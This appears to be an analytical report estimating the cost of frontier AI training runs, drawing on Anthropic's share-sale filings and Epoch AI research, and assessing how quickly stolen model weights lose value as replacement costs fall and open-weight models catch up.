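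The most expensive model released in 2024 cost an estimated $50 million. Judging Amodei's forecast by that figure is a little unfair, because OpenAI did much of the work on GPT-4.5 in 2024 but released it the following February. Even so, Denain and Wu estimate that all the final training runs in OpenAI's 2024 research budget cost about $500 million together. Anthropic told Willison (2025) that its own next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and that future models would be much bigger. In 2025, Grok 4 cost $500 million, a twentieth of the $10 billion forecast.

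Part of the miss may be a matter of definition, because Amodei did not specify whether he meant the cost of the computing used in the final run, the whole development effort or the purchase of the cluster. GPT-4's cluster cost about $800 million to buy, so by that last measure a "billion-dollar model" was already close in 2023. But no published estimate for a 2025 model puts the final run anywhere near $10 billion.

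Forecasts for later decades diverge much further. The 2023 study estimated when a single run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of American GDP in 2021. The estimate was 2032 if costs kept growing by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, and 2040 under the author's preferred assumption that growth would slow to 0.2 after 2025. Epoch AI's median projection in Meyer's article was $140 billion in hardware costs by 2030, and Sevilla called it "a naive extrapolation based on historical data".

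### A cheaper run from a company that spent more

Earlier generations of GPT each used around 100 times more training computation than the one before. But GPT-5, which followed GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI has not confirmed the numbers.

Until about September 2024, most language models received roughly 100 times more computation in pre-training than in post-training. Then developers found ways to train models to reason through problems step by step, which made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these methods let a developer cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend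 $20 million and $2 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. But post-training takes many trial runs, each slower and more expensive on a large model, and people must design suitable tasks and collect suitable data. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models had been better at programming. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

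Chips were scarce too. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP, the size the old pattern implied for GPT-5, would have taken at least 200,000 of them and probably more. Using around half its chips for three months would have left OpenAI short of computing power for customers and experiments.

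Even so, OpenAI's overall spending did not fall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so spending on experiments and other research grew while the flagship's final run shrank. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that company-wide compute spending has kept growing since, roughly tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic.

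The claim that training keeps getting more expensive holds for single runs up to July 2025, but the public evidence after that is mostly about company budgets. The most expensive run also doesn't necessarily produce the model most worth stealing. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training computation. Grok 4 used far more, yet Transformer reports that it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. If GPT-5 did beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks after a cheaper run, then within six months it cost less to replace GPT-4.5 than it had cost to train it.

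Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training computation tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training computation would match it in eight months, after which any further increase would cost as much as enlarging the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there is no public figure to check the prediction against. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

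### What to expect in 2027 and 2028

The simplest projection takes Grok 4's $500 million and applies a constant growth rate from July 2025:

| Growth per year | Reason for the rate | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | the slowdown that Epoch AI's 2023 study expected after 2025 | $1.6 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1.8 times | growth in line with spending on AI chips | $2.1 billion | $3.9 billion |
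| 2.4 times | trend since 2016 | $4.4 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 2.9 times | upper end of the 90% interval for that trend | $7 billion | $20 billion |

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Dividing that by the price-performance gain of 1.38 gives the 1.8, a rough yearly growth factor for spending. If a final run takes a constant share of the world's new chips, its cost should grow at about that pace.

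Grok 4 may be a poor starting point for a projection because its cost was above the trend. Starting from GPT-4 instead, growth of 2.4 times a year gives a cost of $2.7 billion at the end of 2027 and $6.4 billion at the end of 2028. A forecast based on FLOP implies a still lower cost. You expected no pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, such a run would cost $1 billion, and two years of cheaper hardware would reduce that to a little over $500 million. Reinforcement learning would add to the cost, possibly by a lot, because it uses chips inefficiently.

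A lack of money is unlikely to hold developers back at first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and chips, much of it arranged before the company's revenue surged. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Training time is a tighter constraint. The length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach the economic limit of nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need to use more chips at once to sustain that growth. Leading companies have so far expanded faster than the industry as a whole by taking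 a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI argues that as that share grows, total chip production will increasingly limit how fast they can expand.

A reasonable range for the cost of the most expensive final run is therefore $0.5 billion to $4 billion by the end of 2027, and $1 billion to $10 billion by the end of 2028, in amortised 2023 dollars. The bottom of the 2027 range means that no run costs more than Grok 4's. Reaching the top of either range would require a return to the old trend, with at least one developer willing to commit a large part of its chips to a single model for months.

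## What developers' statements and financial filings disclose

Developers know what their models cost and occasionally disclose a figure. An executive's remark or a technical report may give the cost of a single model, but it often doesn't make clear which expenses are included. Financial filings are more reliable because they follow accounting rules and companies can be sued for misleading investors in them. But filings cover the whole company, including the cost of serving customers, so they reveal less about the cost of any one model.

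### Statements about single models

At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million. According to *Wired*, he replied that it had cost more.

Altman did not say which costs he was counting. Cottier and colleagues' cost shares imply that the whole development cost $140 to $190 million, which fits his answer better than their central estimates for the final run, both below $100 million. Those estimates have wide ranges, so he may still have meant the final run alone.

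DeepSeek was much more exact. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024, it describes a predecessor of the V4 models with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It lists the chip-hours and prices them at $2 each:

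| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so no one paid this sum. The company says the sum covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out staff and the purchase of the cluster.

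Many commentators overlooked these exclusions in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3 and they compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in response that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He added that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. In his view, DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older for a good deal less money, roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs.

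Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls on chips, so he had reason to downplay the achievement. But his account does not contradict DeepSeek's number, and the number passes a simple check. Multiplying the active parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. To do that in 2,664,000 GPU-hours, the H800s would have needed to run at 35% of their usual peak, or 23% of the higher peak that Denain and Wu use for models trained with 8-bit numbers, and both rates are ordinary.

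The chip-hours are credible, and the dispute was mostly about how people interpreted them. The $5.6 million is close to what someone with DeepSeek's recipe and access to rented chips would pay to repeat the V3 training run, but it doesn't include the company's other costs. SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion covers hardware that DeepSeek can use for years, on many models and for serving customers, so only part of it counts toward the cost of V3.

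Altman and Amodei gave round numbers without saying how they calculated them, so outsiders can only check whether the numbers are roughly plausible. "A few tens of millions" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is reasonably consistent with the $60 million that the standard formula gives. This mildly supports the engineering estimates, although the $60 million is very rough.

### Anthropic's accounts

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results on 2 November. The registration took effect on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) set the price that day at $83 a share, which brings the company about $79 billion before fees.

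The most useful item in these documents is the company's spending on compute and infrastructure, for all purposes together:

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion |
| Whole of 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion |

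The half-year figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The 2025 figures come from a *Wall Street Journal* report that the newsletter thezvi quotes. The last compute figure is the $18.81 billion that CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives for the first nine months of 2026, minus the figure for the first half. Computing made up more than half of all operating expenses over those nine months.

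Anthropic rents most of this capacity, so in the terms used for single runs these are rental costs, at privately negotiated prices.

Anthropic spent more on computing in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. About half of the quarter's bill, $5.0 billion, paid for capacity booked at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that such capacity costs "significantly more" than the same computing under multi-year contracts. The number of chip-hours therefore grew less than the bill did. The price difference also raises the cost of replacing a model for an actor without long contracts, who would have to pay the short-notice price, if capacity were available at all.

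The half-year and nine-month results for 2026 come from interim statements, which Rijo notes are unaudited. SEC rules require audited annual accounts in a registration statement, so the 2025 total should be more reliable.

The October version also omitted third-quarter revenue and the total of Anthropic's spending commitments. A table of contractual obligations was empty, and had been since the first confidential draft, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The November amendment filled in the table and added the quarter's results. It still lacked the price range, the number of shares on offer and the run-rate revenue at the end of October, which projects recent sales over a full year. It also didn't state how many shares existing holders could sell on each of about 23 possible release dates. A further update on 10 November gave a price range of $70 to $78, 825 million shares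 and a run rate of about $81 billion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*.

Even a complete form would not have revealed what a Claude model costs. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, so outsiders have to work out the research part by subtraction.

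### The part that went to training and research

Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The figures in its table fit together like this:

research and internal use = all compute − serving paying customers − free access

$5.93 billion = $8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion

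The $2.38 billion is Anthropic's cost of revenue, which is what it spends to deliver its products to customers. Most of this is the cost of running Claude for paying users. The $0.64 billion is an upper estimate of the cost of running Claude for free users, and Tom's Hardware does not explain where that estimate comes from.

The remainder of $5.93 billion is a minimum because both deductions may be too large. Cost of revenue can include expenses other than computing, and free use may have cost less than the assumed maximum. But the remainder also covers more than research compute. It includes Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff, some of which is unrelated to building new models. The cost of that unrelated work is unknown, so $5.93 billion may be above or below what Anthropic spent on research compute.

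The same subtraction gives about $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025. Spending on training, research and internal use thus grew almost fivefold in a year, while total spending on compute grew 3.8-fold. Their minimum share of the total rose from about half to two thirds, even though Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the same period. A shortage of chips may partly explain this. Anthropic told investors that demand from customers exceeded its available computing, and it kept a large part of its chips for research when it could have used more of them to serve customers.

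Epoch AI had earlier used press reports from *The Information* to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. The sum of $6.8 billion is 7% below the total in the filing, so the leaked figures seem to have been fairly accurate. If the $4.1 billion is right, Anthropic spent considerably more on research compute in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

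Totals like these also limit what any single model could have cost. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on all its computing in 2025, so Amodei's forecast of a $10 billion model by that year cannot have come true at his own company, unless he was counting the full purchase price of a cluster.

### Spending that Anthropic has already promised

By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. It expects about half, $447.5 billion, to fall due before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Arrangements without a fixed amount, which National Law Review lists separately, may add $150 to $175 billion.

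These are the largest contracts with stated amounts. The amount for Google is from the November amendment, and the others are from October:

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | leased Google TPUs | about $161 billion | five years from delivery |
| Google | cloud computing on TPUs | about $121 billion | July 2033 |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 |
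| Amazon | cloud computing, partly on Amazon's Trainium chips | at least $110 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | cloud computing on Nvidia GPUs | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | up to $44.6 billion | 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | about $41.3 billion | 2034 |

These sums pay for all of Anthropic's computing, so they should not be read as future training costs. Most of the capacity does not exist yet, and Anthropic may never pay some of the money. It can leave the SpaceXAI contract, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

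Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports that about $70 billion of Anthropic's payments under existing computing contracts falls due within twelve months. The company's spending on computing in the third quarter corresponds to about $39 billion a year. If it books the payments as expenses when they fall due, existing contracts alone would raise its computing bill by roughly three quarters. Anthropic also expects to buy more capacity at short notice, which would add to the total.

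Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. Revenue has since risen to a rate of about $81 billion a year, and the company held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale.

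Under its deals with Google and Amazon, Anthropic owes a minimum payment regardless of how much computing it uses. If training is interrupted, an hour when those chips sit idle therefore costs it about as much as an hour of training. Anthropic also links its growing revenue per dollar of computing to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Anyone who wanted to rent tens of thousands of chips next month would be competing with customers who reserved theirs more than a year ago.

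### Growth at Anthropic and OpenAI

Epoch AI finds that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a yearly rate of close to $40 billion.

The totals in the filing give much the same result. Anthropic's spending rose 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, or 4.1-fold a year. Growth was even faster in the latest year, with the bill for the third quarter of 2026 reaching 4.8 times that of a year earlier. But half of that bill was for expensive short-notice capacity, so the increase would have been smaller if Anthropic had bought the same computing under long contracts.

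OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. It filed confidentially for a share sale, but Altman has since said the sale will not happen this year. The closest substitute is a leaked copy of its audited statement for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, and that it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

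That suggests around $16 billion. Part of the money was not for computing, because Microsoft also takes a share of OpenAI's revenue, while payments to other suppliers would be extra. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The second figure is roughly triple the first, in line with Epoch AI's growth rate, but the first is a leaked payment and the second is a plan.

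Both companies' budgets are growing faster than the record cost of a single training run, which has risen by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Serving customers must account for part of the difference, since they used far more computing in 2026 than in 2023. At Anthropic, however, research spending has lately grown even faster than total spending. Unless the cost of its largest runs has grown at that pace too, each one takes a shrinking share of the research money, and the rest pays for more models and more experiments.

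### How much of a research budget ends up in a released model

MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller companies, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on research compute in their prospectuses. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, $48 million on staff, $38 million on running its models for customers, and $86 million on everything else. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, $72 million on staff, and $9 million on serving customers.

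Staff therefore account for about a quarter of the combined spending on people and research compute at both companies, even though the figures appear to include employees outside research. That is below the range Cottier and colleagues found for four older models. Lower salaries in China may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that computing budgets have grown much faster than teams.

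Both companies also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final training runs cost and compare that with the research budget. Denain and Wu did this in March 2026 and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
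| Share of final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs in dollars (derived) | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

They assumed that a company pays for a model's computing some months before releasing it, so they matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. For example, they matched MiniMax's spending up to September 2025 with the models it released in calendar year 2025.

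The estimate for each model starts with the FLOP count from Epoch AI's database and converts it into dollars with the usual formula. Nobody outside the companies knows the true utilisation or price, so the calculation was repeated 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Most draws put pre-training utilisation between 15% and 35% and the price of a chip-hour between $1.50 and $3. Each draw applied the same utilisation and price to every model, on the assumption that these depend mostly on the market and the period. This widens the final range, because an error in the price shifts the estimates for all of a company's models in the same direction instead of averaging out.

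The uncertainty is considerable. MiniMax's largest item, for example, is a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training computation is unknown. Denain and Wu put its cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low because the research budget used to calculate it still includes the Hailuo experiments. Even so, MiniMax's lead over the other two may come from one model whose cost is uncertain.

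A smaller problem is that Denain and Wu give the utilisation of reinforcement learning as 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix, and the lower range would make that part of training much more expensive. The spending figures are also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's other breakdown. MiniMax cannot have spent $142 million in nine months and $141 million in the twelve months that include them unless it spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If its spending in that quarter matched the average of the next three, its share would be about 17% instead of 22.6%.

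The two figures for Z.ai together imply that it spent $33 million in the second half of 2024 and more than five times as much in the next half-year. If the earlier amount is too low, Z.ai's share is too high as well. Z.ai's total also omits any hardware the company owns, but Denain and Wu believe this omission is small.

Correcting these problems would mostly lower the estimated share, so the central finding that final runs account for a minority of these companies' spending on research compute seems sound. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do. During experiments, chips sit idle between runs while staff debug a program or restart a failed job.

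The comparison between companies is weaker. If developers behind the frontier can skip many experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their budgets than of OpenAI's. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of large-scale copying from Claude, fits this pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu regard the three cases as inconclusive. Even MiniMax's fit is uncertain, given the doubts about Hailuo.

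If DeepSeek V3's $5.6 million was a similar share, 9.6 to 22.6%, of the research compute behind it, that research cost about $25 to $58 million. This is several times the figure that made headlines but a small fraction of what OpenAI spent in 2024. It is comparable with what MiniMax and Z.ai paid for a whole year of final runs.

### An illustration for Anthropic

Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of its research compute goes to final runs. As an illustration only, one can apply the three known shares to the $5.93 billion from the first half of 2026:

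| Share taken from | Share | All of Anthropic's final runs in the half-year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | $0.57 billion |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $0.73 billion |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $1.34 billion |

The range of about $0.6 to $1.3 billion covers every model whose training Anthropic paid for in those six months. The company released several models in 2026, including Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. If four models had cost the same amount, each would have cost between $140 and $340 million. The models may also share a single pre-training run, with separate post-training for each. In that case, most of the money would have gone to that one run.

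Engineering estimates of the cost of single models are of the same order. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about $490 million, and the formula gives about $240 million for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's flagship of 2025. Applying the same shares to Anthropic's reported $4.1 billion of research compute in 2025 gives $0.4 to $0.9 billion for all of that year's final runs. That is enough to cover Opus 4, the much cheaper Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some other models.

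The illustration fits less easily with the long-run trend in record costs. If costs grew 2.4 times a year, the most expensive run in mid-2026 would cost about $0.7 billion starting from GPT-4, or $1.2 billion starting from Grok 4. A run of that size would take most or all of the money in the table. Unless Anthropic spread the cost over more than half a year, or spent a larger share on final runs than the other companies did, its largest run was below the trend.

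OpenAI is the only one of the three companies at the frontier, so it is the most natural comparison, and this favours the lower end of the range. But its share dates from 2024, and the shift towards reinforcement learning since then may have made final runs a larger part of the cost.

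## What stolen weights would be worth, and to whom

RAND argues that a thief skips the computing, data and techniques behind a model, and supports this partly by comparing costs. Its 2024 report compares the AI Index's figures for training GPT-4 ($78 million) and Gemini Ultra (nearly $200 million) with the cost of running a model, which is less than half a cent per thousand tokens. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, the report's first author, put the saving higher, at hundreds of millions of dollars at least, and probably a lot more once talent and infrastructure are counted.

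*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent" to having trained the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says closed models are attractive targets because of their cost and because they are, on average, more capable than open-weight ones.

Before frontier models, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) valued the theft of small models inside phone apps by the licence fees and research costs that a thief avoids. It put the research cost at $725,000 for five engineers working for a year. But a thief saves that sum only if they would otherwise have hired the engineers, just as stealing the weights from a $500 million training run saves that much only for someone who would otherwise have paid for the run.

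### What a thief can gain

Replacement cost, rather than the developer's past spending, limits what a thief can gain:

thief's gain ≤ replacement cost + value of what money cannot buy − cost of the theft − extra cost of running the copy

The formula gives only a maximum, because a thief with little use for the model gains much less. Someone who would never have spent $500 million on a model gains less than $500 million by copying one.

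Stealing a model can be worthwhile even when the model would be cheap to replace, because some attackers cannot buy what they want. A government under export controls may be unable to buy enough chips, and a criminal may want a model that nobody monitors.

The cost of running a stolen model is easy to double-count. A rival who would otherwise have trained a similar model would have had to pay to run that model too, so only the difference between the two running costs affects what the stolen weights are worth. For someone who would otherwise have bought access from the developer, the saving is the fees they no longer pay minus the full running cost.

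### How fast a stolen model loses value

Ord (2025) gives two reasons in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* why stolen weights may be worth less than they seem. The cost of training a model of a given capability falls by a factor of about four each year. The thief also has to pay for inference, the computation a model uses each time it answers.

The cost of replacing any one model falls after its release, even if newer models cost more. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, described a scenario in which training computation levels off near that of GPT-4 while developers use a hundred times more computation per answer. Stealing the newest model would then save no more than the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which would keep falling. But training computation did not level off, since Grok 4 used over 20 times as much as GPT-4.

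The factor of four has two parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly gain from better algorithms at about 3 times and the gain in computing per dollar at about 1.3 times, which multiply to 3.9. After t years, then:

replacement cost = original cost ÷ 4^t

A final run that costs $500 million today would cost $250 million to match in six months, $125 million in a year, and about $31 million in two years.

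RAND's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022. By the time RAND published its report in 2024, matching GPT-4 would have cost around $7 million according to the formula. At the end of that year, DeepSeek trained V3, a better model than the original GPT-4, for $5.6 million in chip-hours. Neither figure includes staff, data or experiments.

### How certain the fourfold fall is

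Several estimates agree on roughly this pace. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares three in which costs or computation halve every six to eight months. However, one is a guess by Amodei, and another, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the cost of running models rather than training them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

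The threefold gain from algorithms comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. A newer study by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, includes more recent models. It combines the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score and relates that score to training computation:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained all the sizes in each family in the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, a year.

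The result depends heavily on which model family k is taken from. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues cannot explain the difference and give an overall range of 1 to 50.

Replacement cost depends on how quickly others can catch up with a capability that already exists. Catching up is easier than being first, because followers know the capability is achievable and may be able to train on the first model's outputs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the risks of advanced AI, tried to measure the pace of catch-up directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis tracked the least computation any model had needed to reach each level of a benchmark index. That minimum fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level and by a factor of nearly 60 a year in a weighted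 average.

Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000, and a critic in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* called the method unreliable. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high estimates. Leaving them out lowered the average only to 44 and did not change the median, and the critic withdrew that objection. Another objection still stands. Developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, so newer, cheaper models may be less capable than their scores suggest. But the critic agreed that 3 was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

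Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates of pre-training progress that run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author, Anson Ho, offers a best guess of 10 that includes post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Here is what some of these estimates would do to the value of the $500 million run, if hardware adds a factor of 1.3 a year:

| Estimate | Fall in computation per year | Fall in cost per year | After six months | After one year |
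|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimate, as used by Ord | 3 times | 4 times | $250 million | $125 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 8 times | $180 million | $60 million |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 13 times | $140 million | $40 million |
| MIRI's overall expectation | 20 times | 26 times | $100 million | $20 million |
| MIRI's weighted average | 60 times | 78 times | $60 million | $6 million |

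The true fall could also be slower than fourfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important innovations save more computation in larger training runs. In its experiments, a modern transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from developers training bigger models, and an imitator who trains a smaller one would not get all of it. The paper estimates a gain of only 2.23 times a year, although this required extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

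Secrecy is another reason to treat these rates with caution. They describe the best models anyone has trained, and an actor who doesn't know the latest methods can't match them. Ho says that developers' methods vary in quality, and that this could make the real rate as much as nine times slower than one of his earlier estimates. The fourfold figure is probably conservative for a capable developer, but it may be too fast for an isolated group with little expertise.

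### The bill for running the copy

Nevo calls the cost of inference negligible, while Ord expects it to be most of a thief's total cost. They assume different amounts of use.

Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a model of that size takes at least 20 of these chips. At $2 per chip-hour, they cost $40 an hour, which a small criminal group could afford. Serving millions of customers costs far more, and a thief who wanted to do that would still have to pay for it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on delivering its products, while all its final training runs, the expense a thief would avoid, probably cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion.

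Running costs matter more for models that reason at length before answering. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training, so a hundredfold increase in inference matches about 25 times more pre-training. A thief would have to pay for the extra inference again with every answer.

An old copy also becomes expensive to run compared with newer models. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of that drop comes from newer models that do the same work with less computation. A thief holding last year's model benefits from cheaper chips and better serving software, but the model itself doesn't get any smaller. Eventually, paying for legal access to a newer model costs less than running the stolen one.

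### Free models and the next frontier model

Open-weight models limit the value of a theft even more than falling training costs do, because they reduce the cost of replacing a stolen model to almost nothing. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives its previous estimate, from October 2025, as three months. Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

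In January 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index than Grok 4, the $500 million model from July 2025 (148.2 against 147.4). Epoch estimates that Kimi took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's total. That much compute would cost about $9 million at 35% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour.

So less than seven months after its release, Grok 4 had a free substitute, at least for users who care about the abilities that index measures. The two scores are too close to show which model is better. Grok 4 was also inefficient for its size, and rivals would have to spend more to catch up with a developer whose models get more out of each FLOP.

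A thief needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's frontier. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, published lags usually measure how long ago the frontier was where the laggard is now. The two lags are the same if everyone improves steadily. But SemiAnalysis argues in *Are open models catching up* that progress comes in cycles, in which a frontier developer makes an advance, such as reasoning, and others then work out how to copy it. Weights stolen just after such an advance could stay valuable for longer than four months, while weights stolen late in the cycle might be worth little within weeks.

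A gap on a general index can also hide gaps in particular skills. In May 2026, Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). This suggests the general US lead had become small, but does not show that the Chinese model was equally good at hacking.

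A competitor can also lower its replacement cost by distilling from the closed model through ordinary paid access. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

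Distilled models, especially small ones, perform worse than the original. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distillation also requires access to the original, so if a developer keeps its strongest model to itself, competitors cannot distill it, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

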